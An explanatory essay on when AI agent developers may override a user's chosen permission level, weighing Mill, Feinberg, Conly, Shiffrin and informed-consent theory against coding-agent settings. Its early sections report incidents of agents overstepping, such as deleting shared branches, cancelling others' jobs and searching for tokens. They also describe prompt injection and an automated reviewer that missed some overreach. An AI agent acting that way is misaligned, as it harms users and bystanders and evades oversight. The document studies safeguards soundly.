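# When should AI developers override a user's chosen level of agent risk?

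## Agent risk settings and what it means to override them

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to act on a user's behalf, often taking many actions in a row without supervision. It may run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or spend money. A chatbot's mistake usually causes harm only if a person acts on it. An agent can cause harm directly, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues note in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a study of 30 widely used products.

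Many agents let their users decide how much the agent does without a check. The developer, meaning the company that builds or sells the agent, decides which settings users can choose from. Sometimes a user wants the agent to work uninterrupted and the developer thinks that is too dangerous. If the developer keeps a safety limit in force after the user has declined it, the limit is an override. When a developer may do this depends a good deal on exactly what the user declined, so this section starts with the settings.

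### What an agent does, and why it stops to ask

Coding agents are the clearest example of how agents work. Suppose a programmer asks one to find out why a login page fails and fix it. The language model inside the agent produces a command, such as one that opens a file. Ordinary software around the model runs the command and returns the result, and the model then produces the next command. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the programmer looks at the outcome. Safeguards either intervene before a command runs or limit what it can access while running.

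How much the user does while an agent works can vary widely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five roles for the user. An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. A consultant gives feedback while the agent does the planning and most of the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password or a step that needs sign-off. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

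Feng and colleagues apply all five roles to one request, a report on generative AI's effect on the US economy, while keeping the model and its tools fixed. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. Even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step. Since somebody chooses the level of autonomy, it makes sense to ask whose choice should win.

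The case for having an agent stop and ask the user rests on the ways the agent can go wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its coding agent, lists four. The agent may be overeager, for example searching configuration files for another access token after a login error. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a private test copy. An attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own.

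The post's examples, which Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, are mostly of the first two kinds. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on one machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name on a computing cluster, which could have belonged to someone else.

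### Prompts, reviewers and sandboxes

The oldest safeguard is the approval prompt, which shows the user an action and waits for a yes or no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies the safeguards in current agents and identifies runtime approval as the only category that pauses the agent for a human decision. Depending on the product, the user approves a single command, a whole plan, or a request to step outside an isolated area. A permission mode determines which actions an agent may take without asking. Prompts reduce risk only to the extent that users read them, and users who answer dozens a day tend to stop reading.

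In automated review, a second model decides whether to approve the agent's actions, in place of the user. As Anthropic described the feature when it introduced it in Claude Code in March 2026, a fast filter first gives a yes or no, erring towards blocking, and a slower pass then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so a plausible excuse or a planted instruction cannot reach it directly.

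Anthropic tested this reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases of overreach. It blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreach cases, though 52 cases is a small sample and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. In most of the misses, the reviewer classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, it interpreted "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

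A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, whatever it tries to do, so it doesn't depend on this kind of judgement. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses the operating system to restrict shell commands, which by default can write only inside the working folder and contact only approved network addresses. It doesn't cover the agent's own file-editing tools or its control of the screen, and everything inside the boundary, including the project, stays exposed. Anthropic considers it insufficient by itself for fully unattended runs. A container or virtual machine, in effect a walled-off computer within the computer, adds an outer boundary.

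Each safeguard would affect the branch-deleting agent differently. A prompt gives the user a chance to notice that the command targets the shared server. The automated reviewer should block the deletion because the request was vague and the loss would be irreversible. The sandbox stops the command unless the server is on the approved list.

### From approving everything to approving nothing

Claude Code offers nearly the whole range in one product. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes:

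| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user approves or refuses each action |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands | The user approves or refuses each action |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that the automated reviewer passes | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Don't ask | Actions the user approved in advance | The software refuses them |
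| Auto | Whatever passes automated review | The reviewer blocks it and the agent looks for another way |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions still meet a prompt or a refusal |

The last row matters most for overrides. In bypass mode, nearly all actions run without approval prompts or automated checks, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. The danger also depends on where the agent runs and how carefully the user reviews its actions. Bypass mode in a sealed virtual machine with nothing valuable in it may well put less at risk than manual mode on a company laptop where a tired employee keeps approving prompts.

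Choosing bypass mode is also weak evidence that a user is willing to accept more risk, because they may just be tired of interruptions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that they tended toward one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automated review that users had little control over.

Michael and Roesner also distinguish product-level policies, which are the same for every user, from user-level policies, which follow what the individual wants. Their example of a product-level policy is a rule that blocks passport details from going to any website other than a recognised airline's. The rule applies even to a customer who wants a specialist booking service to have those details. In these terms, an override is a product-level limit that prevails over a user-level choice.

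### Five degrees of intervention

A developer who dislikes a setting has options well short of banning it. Public health has a familiar scale for such options, the "intervention ladder" of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. The version in the Council's *Responding to public health threats* (2022) runs from doing nothing, through information and defaults, to restricting choice and finally removing it. The original 2007 ladder, reproduced in Hampshire County Council's *The Ladder of Intervention*, also had a rung for disincentives such as cigarette taxes. For agent settings, five degrees of intervention are enough.

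The mildest step a developer can take is to warn the user that a setting is dangerous but do nothing more. A stronger step is to choose the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company moved new sessions on its individual and team plans from prompts to automated review in August 2026, and users can switch back with a keystroke. Neither step is an override, because users can still choose the setting they want.

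Adding friction means making a setting tedious to reach. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code users cannot enter bypass mode from a session that began without it. They have to enable it at launch, such as with an option whose name contains "dangerously", and the first time they must accept responsibility in a warning dialog. This too falls short of an override as long as a user who persists gets through. The boundary between friction and an override is not sharp, however. A dialog takes ten seconds, but a week-long approval procedure would amount to a refusal for a freelancer with a deadline on Friday.

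A developer can also allow a setting only under certain conditions. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code will not start in bypass mode with full administrator rights unless it detects a recognised sandbox. This overrides the choice of a programmer who insists on administrator rights on a laptop without a sandbox, but not the choice of one who moves the work into a container. Refusing a setting outright overrides the choice of everyone who wants it. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's chat mode, it required approval for every action under a permission policy, and they found no way to turn this off.

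Two similar cases are not overrides. First, a company's administrator can block bypass mode for its staff. The organisation is then choosing its own settings, so the developer is not overriding anyone, though the employee may not notice the difference. Second, a product can loosen a limit that the user wanted. Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking while the setting was "Needs approval". That fault is not an override, because an override restricts the agent more than the user wants.

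*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the ladder assumes people are most autonomous when nobody intervenes, and proposes a two-sided version in which an intervention can add to autonomy as well as subtract from it. The objection also applies to agents, at least for the lower degrees. A clear warning takes nothing away from the user, and a good sandbox may let people delegate work they would otherwise have done themselves.

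In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) offer a seven-step scale for how far an agent should share its user's risk attitude, which is the weight a person gives to good and bad possible outcomes, given their probabilities. The scale runs from pure deference to a single attitude that the developer fixes for everyone. The step next to pure deference is "deference with guardrails", where the agent follows the user's attitude unless it counts as unreasonable. This scale concerns how the agent itself weighs risks, whereas a permission mode constrains the agent from outside, but both require someone to decide which attitudes are unreasonable.

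### A whole mode or a single action

A developer can leave bypass mode available and still stop particular actions inside it. Claude Code does this with commands it recognises as deleting the user's home folder or the root of the disk. In a terminal session, it shows a prompt even in bypass mode and denies the command if nobody responds within two minutes. Recent versions include a separate switch that turns off this check, so the check slows down a user who finds the switch but doesn't override their choice.

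Anthropic designed auto mode's automated reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even when the user asks for it. The user can still get around this limit by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand.

Blocking a single action inconveniences the user far less than withdrawing a mode. The programmer occasionally loses a few seconds but keeps almost all the time that bypass mode saves. But the software has to recognise the action, and Anthropic warns that its deletion check can miss some commands and that it covers only two, although others can delete the same folders. Withdrawing the mode avoids this problem but prevents many harmless uses along with the few harmful ones. An argument that justifies blocking one action may therefore not justify withdrawing the whole mode.

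### Three reasons and an invented programmer

Developers might override a user's risk setting for three reasons. First, the user may be harmed, for instance by losing years of files. Limiting people's choices against their will for their own good is paternalism, which many philosophers find easier to defend when the choice was not informed and voluntary. Second, the user may not have understood the choice. Accepting a warning dialog is weak evidence that a person knows how often things go wrong or how badly. Third, the agent may harm people who did not choose the setting, such as a colleague whose job it cancels or a client whose records it leaks. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly separate developers' duties to users from their duties to society.

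The reasons often arrive together, but they call for different remedies. Better information could cure a misunderstanding. It would do nothing for the client.

In an example with invented figures, a freelance programmer runs 1,000 agent sessions a year in bypass mode. Skipping the checks saves her time worth $2,000 a year, or $2 a session. Each session carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of a disaster that closer checking would have prevented.

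Over a year she can expect 1,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.05 disasters, or one every twenty years. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^1,000, or about 4.9%, in a year and about 39% over ten years at the same pace. On average, the $2,000 saving and the losses cancel out if each disaster costs $40,000 ($2,000 ÷ 0.05). People disagree about whether the average is the right measure for someone whom one disaster could bankrupt.

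The case does not specify what the disaster is. If the agent destroys the programmer's own work, the loss falls on the person who took the $2,000, but if it publishes a client's customer database, much of the harm falls on people who never saw the setting. The case also does not specify whether she has any idea of the odds. Her own experience would be a poor guide, because about 95 of every hundred programmers in her position would finish the year without a disaster.

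## Arguments about protecting users from their own choices

Suppose the freelance programmer keeps no client data on her laptop, so her agent could destroy her own work but harm no one else. May the developer still enforce a limit she has declined? Philosophers have debated a closely related question since the nineteenth century, but mostly about governments, and their answers apply only partly to software companies.

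### Mill and the unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant", though others may argue or plead with him. Mill applied this principle to social pressure as well as law, because he thought public opinion could be harder to escape than government.

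Later in *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone who sees him may seize him and turn him back. Mill sees no real loss of liberty here, since the man does not want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible and not certain, Mill argues that only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and let him cross. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people too delirious or agitated to think.

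Bypass mode resembles the bridge that is dangerous but not certain to cause a fall. At odds of 1 in 20,000 a session, Mill would advise warning the programmer and leaving the choice to her. A command that deletes her whole home folder is closer to the certain fall. The damage is nearly certain and takes a fraction of a second, and hardly anyone who turned on bypass mode to fix a login page wants it. Stopping that command long enough to ask her fits Mill's reasoning well, but refusing to run it after she has said yes does not.

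Mill argues that the law may require a warning label on poison because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the bottle contains it. He objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, since this would always be expensive and sometimes impossible. He also thinks that a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to get differs from a ban only in degree. By the same reasoning, a developer may warn users before they enable a risky agent setting, but making the setting much harder to enable partly bans it.

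### Soft and hard paternalism

A limit can protect someone without being paternalistic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin proposes that an act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do the person good.

An override meets the consent condition by definition, because the user has declined the limit. It is harder to show that an override interferes with the user's liberty. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has interfered with. A user whose developer never offered bypass mode may be in a similar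 position.

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986), part of a treatise on the limits of the criminal law, distinguishes hard from soft paternalism, and most later writers start from that distinction. A hard paternalist would protect competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices, while a soft paternalist interferes only when a choice is not voluntary enough to count as the person's own. According to Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree, reduced by pressure from others, factual mistakes, emotional turmoil, bad reasoning and lack of thought. For example, someone who mistakes a shaker of white poison for salt has not chosen to eat poison.

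Feinberg holds that the larger and less reversible the harm a choice risks, the more voluntary the choice must be. A user who lets an agent act freely on a folder of test data hardly needs to reflect, but one who does the same with the only copy of ten years' work needs to reflect a good deal. In an earlier essay, which Arneson quotes in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), Feinberg also accepted temporary interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary. A soft paternalist can therefore accept a dialog that checks whether users understand bypass mode, provided that those who do can use it.

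Other writers call paternalism "soft" when its methods are mild, regardless of how informed or voluntary the choice is. An intervention can be soft in one sense but not the other. Dragging a man back from a bridge he wrongly believes is safe is soft in Feinberg's sense, but the method is forceful. Raising cigarette prices for well-informed smokers is fairly mild, but it is hard paternalism in Feinberg's sense if the aim is to protect their own health.

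The best-known defenders of mild methods are the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who call their position libertarian paternalism. They favour "nudges", which change how choices are presented without forbidding any option or making one much more expensive. Their standard example is a pension scheme that enrols new employees automatically and lets them leave easily. More people then save, largely because people tend to stay with the default. Dworkin doubts that this is paternalism, since it need not interfere with anyone's liberty, and suggests that "benevolence" would be an equally good name for it.

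Claude Code's auto-mode default is a nudge, because users can undo it with a keystroke. Critics object that such defaults exploit inertia and may depend on people not noticing them. Dworkin cites some evidence against the second objection from end-of-life care, where a default kept its effect even after researchers told people about it. But a default does not protect users who deliberately switch it off, and they are the users whose choices a developer would be overriding.

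### The case for overruling a clear choice

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2012) argues that the law should stop people from making mistakes that defeat their own goals. Her opening example is a man about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She says a bystander should grab his arm even if he has been told what it is and refuses to believe it. Conly thinks many ordinary choices, such as smoking or running up debts, are essentially the same, because people reason badly and get results they never wanted.

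Correcting the error would be better, but Conly holds that information often fails to do so. About 20% of American adults smoked when she wrote, after decades of health warnings, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't. She also argues that no clear line separates informed from uninformed people. Someone may "sort of know" that an activity is dangerous without picturing life after an accident. She finds no sharp boundary between discouraging an act and forbidding it either, since a high enough price keeps people from buying as surely as a ban. She concludes that the only limit on paternalism is whether it does more good than harm, counting the psychological and social harm it causes.

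Her doubt about what counts as informed applies directly to agents. A programmer can agree that disasters happen once in 20,000 sessions without imagining opening a project folder and finding it empty. The evidence from smoking is less useful because nicotine is addictive, unlike permission settings. Developers can therefore learn little from the failure of health warnings about whether a good warning would work on programmers.

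Jessica Begon notes in *Recent Work on: Paternalism* that Arneson defended an extreme form of antipaternalism in 1980 and later changed his mind. He also objects to antipaternalism on grounds of fairness, saying it looks like "an ideology of the good choosers". Some people are bad at making choices, often through no fault of their own. Paternalistic rules mostly help these people, who tend to be worse off already.

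An invented example shows what this could mean for agents. One hundred users each have the programmer's yearly saving of $2,000 and her 0.05 expected disasters. Eighty of them keep backups and would lose $5,000 in a disaster, while the other twenty keep none and would lose $200,000. Together they save $200,000 a year, but their expected losses are 80 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $20,000 for those with backups and 20 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $200,000 for those without. As a group, they are $20,000 a year worse off than if bypass mode did not exist.

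Withdrawing the mode would therefore narrowly pass Conly's test. It would cost each careful user $1,750 a year (the $2,000 saving minus $250 in expected losses) and leave each careless one $8,000 better off. Allowing bypass mode only on machines with a backup would do much better. All 100 users would keep their savings, expected losses would fall to $25,000, and the group would come out $175,000 ahead, less the cost of the backups. So even someone who accepts cost-benefit analysis as the only limit has reason to look for a less restrictive measure than a ban.

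### Sovereignty and the medicine cabinet

Feinberg would reject this calculation. He wrote that the life a rash person endangers "belongs to him and to no one else". On his view, people keep the full right to decide even if they decide badly or later regret it. Arneson illustrates this with young people who take up smoking knowing that older smokers tend to wish they hadn't. For Feinberg, if their choice is voluntary enough now, the prospect of later regret doesn't justify overriding it.

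Arneson calls the absolute version of this view fanaticism. Infringements of any right can be large or small, and a government that dictates its citizens' religion takes far more from them than one that imposes a small safety rule. If the infringement is slight and the harm enormous, he thinks preventing the harm should take priority. Losing a permission mode in one product is surely a slight infringement. But the harm the developer wants to prevent is also usually smaller than in the philosophers' examples, where people die. Destroyed files can ruin a freelancer, but they can also be a nuisance that takes up an afternoon.

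Jessica Flanigan's work is a closer match to the case of AI agents because it concerns access to a risky product. In *Three arguments against prescription requirements* (2012), she starts from the rule that doctors may not treat competent patients against their will, even if refusing treatment will kill them. Although doctors know more about medicine, patients know more about how a treatment fits into their lives, and decisions about their bodies are theirs to make. Flanigan argues that the same reasons give patients a right to take medicines without a doctor's permission. She would keep labels and expert advice, and she accepts limits on antibiotics because their overuse harms other people.

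Conly draws the opposite lesson from prescription rules. She points out that most people accept them because they recognise that patients often cannot understand the facts even after reading about them. Flanigan would reply that people have got used to an injustice. Part of Flanigan's case depends on people's special authority over their own bodies, which does not extend to their laptops. Her argument about who has the relevant knowledge applies more easily to software.

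### Insult, ignorance and the slippery slope

Many opponents of paternalism object to its motive. They say it is insulting to assume that someone cannot be trusted to run her own life. Begon reports the common reply that everyone reasons badly some of the time, so acting on this fact need not demean anybody. A limit that applies to all users also singles nobody out. The reply is weaker when a user has shown that she understands the danger, because a developer who overrides her choice is discounting evidence about her. Begon also describes a subtler version of the objection, that respect for a person's autonomy is a reason not to act on distrust even when the distrust is fully justified.

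A developer that limits the risk users can take with an agent may distrust the agent more than the users. In Mill's example, a passer-by stops someone from crossing an unsafe bridge that the passer-by did not build. An AI developer built the agent, so it can make the agent less likely to delete things without overriding anyone's choice. A company that stops letting users bypass approval prompts because its agent is unreliable is hardly insulting them, though a user may fairly ask why the company responds to the agent's unreliability by limiting her.

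A second worry is that outsiders misjudge what people want. In his review of *Against Autonomy* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dworkin lists people who rank something above their health, including cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to stay fertile and physicians who risk their lives to prove a hypothesis. A paternalist can answer that she interferes only with people's means, not their goals. Dworkin calls this weak paternalism in his encyclopedia entry. It would justify restraining a man who jumps out of a window because he expects to float, but not one who jumps because he values spontaneity.

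A developer that collects reports from thousands of sessions can estimate how often an agent causes disasters far better than any one user can. The user is better placed to judge how much a disaster would harm her, because she knows whether the folder holds a thesis or scratch files and whether last night's backup worked. Calculating the expected loss requires both the probability of a disaster and the size of the loss. This favours telling the user the odds and letting her weigh them against what she could lose, unless the developer can check for itself what is on the machine.

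Some also fear that paternalism has no stopping point. *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, a set of course notes that covers Feinberg, lists whiskey, fried foods and rock climbing as things that could be banned next. Conly answers that she would reject any measure that takes more from people than it gives them. Soft paternalism can expand too. Begon observes that its defenders may interfere to check whether a choice is voluntary, and may ban an activity for everyone because many people take it up without thinking.

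Conly's answer works only if someone measures the burden that overrides place on users. That may be difficult for a developer, because this burden is less visible than the harms that overrides prevent. If an agent wipes a disk, the user complains and the press may report it. If ten thousand users each lose four minutes a day to prompts, nobody at the company has to answer for it. A developer that adds a limit after every incident and never measures the lost time will gradually impose more overrides than Conly's test allows.

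### When a company does the refusing

Most of this literature concerns states. Conly wants an elected government to pass paternalistic laws and does not recommend that individuals interfere with one another. Feinberg wrote about criminal prohibitions and, according to Arneson, takes no position on whether private individuals may act on paternalistic reasons. States can also punish people, which a developer does not do by withholding a mode. In his review of Conly, Dworkin argues that imprudence is not a proper ground for punishment, but he leaves room for permits and technical fixes.

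Declining to build a bypass mode may not interfere with anybody. A programmer who wants a mode that no company has built is as free as she was before agents existed, and nobody owes her one. Under Dworkin's first condition, which requires interference, declining to build the mode looks like the father's bequest. Removing a mode that customers paid for and built their work around is different, because it takes away something they had. Preventing them from modifying the software on their own computers is also different.

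A law that forced developers to withdraw the mode would be what Dworkin calls impure paternalism, because it would restrict developers to protect users. Mill objected to bans on selling poison because he thought they infringed the buyer's liberty.

Seana Shiffrin's *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) argues that people can be paternalistic without interfering, for example by refusing to help. On her account, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for someone else's, on a matter that is properly the other person's to decide, because they think their judgement is better. A student who won't help another with a maths problem is being paternalistic if she thinks the struggle will be good for him, but not if she refuses because she is tired. Shiffrin mainly applies this account to courts that decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts.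 A judge may do so because the state should not assist in exploitation, rather than to protect the weaker party from a foolish bargain.

Two developers could therefore refuse the same mode and only one of them be paternalistic. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether each would still refuse if it were certain that the user understood and accepted the risk. A developer worried only about misunderstanding would relent. One that still refused because it thought the user foolish to accept such odds would be paternalistic in Shiffrin's sense. One that refused because it did not want to make a tool that wipes people's disks would be deciding about its own conduct, much like a locksmith who won't sell lock picks. The user loses her $2,000 in both of the last two cases, but Shiffrin's account covers only whether the refusal disrespects her, not the size of her loss.

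How much a developer's refusal harms a user depends mainly on the alternatives. Mill's defence of free trade assumed that buyers could supply themselves elsewhere, and a programmer who can switch to a rival agent the same afternoon has little reason to complain. If a handful of companies sell all the agents worth using, and all of them refuse, the effect is much like a ban. Switching may also mean rebuilding a year's worth of custom tools. A developer with a stronger market position is therefore less able to defend a refusal by saying that it merely declined to help.

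Companies also lack the accountability that Conly counts on, since users cannot vote a product manager out of office. Dworkin reports Sunstein's view that officials who set a default to steer people should disclose it and submit it to public scrutiny. A developer could meet a similar standard by publishing the incident rates behind an override, along with an estimate of what users lose because of it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". The paper is about AI systems that promote human flourishing, but the distinction also applies to permission modes. A user who asks her agent never to let her enter bypass mode on her work laptop has consented to that limit, whereas a limit that the company imposes on everyone lacks the authority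 of such consent.

Developers rarely have a single motive. A company may want to protect its users and also avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Under a strict reading of Dworkin's third condition, any such extra motive means that the override is not paternalistic, which makes it too easy for developers to escape the charge of paternalism. Dworkin asks whether the condition is too strong. When an override serves the developer's reputation, users can also object that they bear a burden for the company's peace of mind. Commercial interest can also discourage overrides, since an agent that never stops to ask gets more work done and may bring in more revenue. Mill regarded the alcohol trade's interest in heavy drinking as "a real evil" that justified restrictions on sellers, even though he opposed restricting the drinkers.

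### Developers as fiduciaries

When one side of a relationship knows far more than the other and could exploit them, the law commonly makes the stronger party a fiduciary, who must act loyally and in the other's best interests, as a doctor must towards a patient. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Jacob Erickson (2026) proposes the same standard for conversational AI and suggests that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the systems. They would have to disclose conflicts of interest, and the system might decline to answer where a conflict could seriously harm the user.

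Erickson considers the objection that a fiduciary would violate users' autonomy. If someone asks for advice on the best vape, he thinks the system should warn them about the risk but still provide the information. He would reserve refusal for egregious cases. He doesn't specify exactly when the system should refuse, but he suggests considering how severe, likely and sudden the harm is, and whether it affects anyone besides the user.

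Applied to permission modes, a fiduciary duty would both restrict and empower developers. A developer could not override users to protect its own reputation without at least telling them that this was the reason. But a duty to pursue users' best interests would also give the developer a continuing reason to second-guess their choices, which an ordinary seller lacks. Erickson bases the duty on the way chatbots present themselves as friends and advisers, which does not describe coding agents well. A better basis might be that the agent holds the user's passwords and acts in her name.

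### An expert on her own machine

A security engineer might run bypass mode on her own computer, outside any sandbox, after reading the incident reports and testing her backups. The machine holds nobody else's data or credentials.

Mill would have the developer warn the engineer once and then leave her alone. He could accept a pause before a command that erases her home folder, because she almost certainly doesn't want that, but she should be able to switch the pause off. Feinberg's soft paternalism supports nearly the same conclusion. The developer may check that she knows what she is doing, but must then respect her choice, however reckless it looks. Flanigan would probably add that the engineer should not have to prove her qualifications first, just as a patient should not need a doctor's signature to get medication. Thaler and Sunstein would start her session in a safer mode and let her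 leave it with a keystroke.

On Shiffrin's account, withholding the mode is paternalistic if the company does it because it thinks it knows better than the engineer how she should treat her own files, but not if it does it because two modes cost more to maintain than one. A fiduciary of Erickson's kind would advise her candidly, disclose any interest of its own, and probably give her what she asked for, since wiping a laptop that has good backups is far from egregious.

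Conly would not exempt the engineer for being an expert, because experts misjudge risks too. But if her losses are like those of the careful users in the invented group, she accepts $250 a year in expected damage to save $2,000 worth of time. A limit would then cost her more than it saved, and so fail Conly's own test. However, the developer may be unable to tell her from a user who ticked the same boxes and never made a backup. If so, withdrawing the mode from everyone may save more than it costs overall, and the engineer would lose $1,750 a year to protect other users from their own carelessness.

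## When accepting a risk counts as valid consent

Suppose a security engineer with tested backups and a user who has never made a backup accept the same warning. A soft paternalist would let the developer protect them from their own choices only if they had not validly consented to the risk. The developer could therefore step in for the user if he had not really chosen the risk, but would have no such reason to override the engineer if her consent was valid.

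Philosophers have worked out the conditions of valid consent mostly for surgery and drug trials, where a patient's agreement releases a doctor from a duty not to cut or inject. A user who lets an agent act freely on her files does something similar, since deleting them without her permission would wrong her.

### Authorising and signing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent must be informed and voluntary, and must come from someone competent to make the decision. Being informed usually means that someone discloses the relevant facts and the person understands them.

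Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp accept the list as a summary of what hospitals and regulators look for, but not as a definition. They point out in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), that a doctor undergoing a familiar procedure can give well-informed consent without anyone telling her anything. The engineer, who has read the incident reports, is in the same position with bypass mode.

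Faden and Beauchamp think "informed consent" has two different meanings. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally gives someone permission to act, with a substantial understanding of the matter and substantial freedom from other people's control. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders has not given this kind of consent. The second is effective consent, which satisfies whatever rules an institution applies.

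Authorisation and effective consent can each occur without the other. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old decides after long thought to give a kidney to her twin, in a state where people cannot consent to surgery until they are twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent is not effective. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient had not.

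A click in a warning dialog is effective consent under the developer's own rules. Whether it is also an authorisation depends on the user's state of mind. *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* argues against separating the two so sharply, because rules that accept a signature as consent also treat the signer as having decided autonomously, even if she did not.

### How voluntary is voluntary enough

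Joel Feinberg held that a choice to accept a risk must be more fully voluntary when the possible harm is larger or less reversible. He applied the same reasoning to probability, so a 50% chance of serious injury calls for a more voluntary choice than a 20% chance.

Feinberg thought that knowing the facts might not be enough for the gravest risks. Someone about to start taking heroin may be only dimly aware of what addiction is like, and he suggested that talking to advanced addicts first might help. A developer could similarly show users an account from someone who lost a project.

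The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock object that this scale is inconsistent with the priority Feinberg gives to self-determination, because it in effect weighs self-determination against well-being. Such weighing could let a developer practice hard paternalism while calling itself a soft paternalist, by raising the standard until nobody who wanted bypass mode met it. Feinberg was aware of this danger. In 1971 he had required a fully deliberate choice, but he later dropped that requirement because so few acts would meet it that soft paternalism would differ little in practice from hard.

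One reply is that a mistake about whether someone has really chosen a risk is more serious when the possible harm is grave, so it makes sense to check more carefully. A bank asks for more proof of identity before a large transfer without judging whether the transfer is wise. This reasoning supports asking for better evidence that a choice is voluntary. It supports requiring a more considered choice less strongly, since a rash person may sincerely choose to take grave risks.

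Feinberg argued that observers impose their own values when they raise the standard for valid consent because a person's goal doesn't seem worth the danger. But if the person doesn't know of a safer way to reach the same goal, her choice is less voluntary, and the remedy is to tell her. If she still prefers the riskier way, Feinberg would normally let her take it. A developer could test its own checks by describing a user who would pass them and still get bypass mode. If it can't describe one, its checks effectively ban the mode for everyone.

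Arneson, who accepts some hard paternalism, thinks Feinberg was too quick to dismiss a rival view that drops these tests. On that view, a competent adult's uncoerced choice stands as long as it wrongs nobody else. Arneson notes that a person's settled values can include a tendency to decide on impulse. A programmer who always clicks through warnings, and is content to live that way, may have chosen as genuinely as anyone.

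### Telling people and making sure they understand

People often agree to things they don't understand. In a 2001 study of American cancer patients in clinical trials, 29% wrongly believed that the treatment being tested was already proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Millum and Bromwich cite these figures in *Informed Consent* (2021) and ask why so few researchers or ethicists seem alarmed.

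They argue that valid consent requires much less understanding than people assume. A person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is agreeing to. The separate purpose of disclosure is to stop the other party from controlling her decision by withholding facts. Researchers must disclose any fact they know if they have reason to think it relevant and judge that she would reasonably expect to hear it.

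Millum and Bromwich support this with a pair of cases. In the first, a researcher knows of two risks of a drug, describes both, and adds that there may be unknown ones. In the second, a researcher says exactly the same but also knows of a third risk and doesn't disclose it. The two participants understand the same things, but only the second one's consent seems invalid, so the difference must lie in what the second researcher withheld.

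Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), agrees that withholding facts can invalidate consent but thinks people must also understand the major risks. He imagines a medic who finds a refugee trapped in a ruined shelter. Moving the refugee at once carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Engineers could move the refugee safely, but the shelter has a 10% chance of collapsing before they arrive. The two share no language, so the medic gestures and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has withheld nothing he could have conveyed, but Dougherty denies that the thumbs-up is valid consent. He concludes that a person must know the major risks and benefits, their rough size, and the alternatives. She can take responsibility for not knowing finer details, such as those in terms and conditions of reasonable length that she chose not to read.

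The two views differ when a user skims a fair warning and assumes that a reputable company wouldn't release anything that could erase her disk. Millum and Bromwich could accept her consent as valid, provided she knows that the agent will act without asking. Dougherty's principle would make it invalid if the developer knew she had missed the danger. A developer rarely knows that a particular user has missed the danger, though it may know that many users do.

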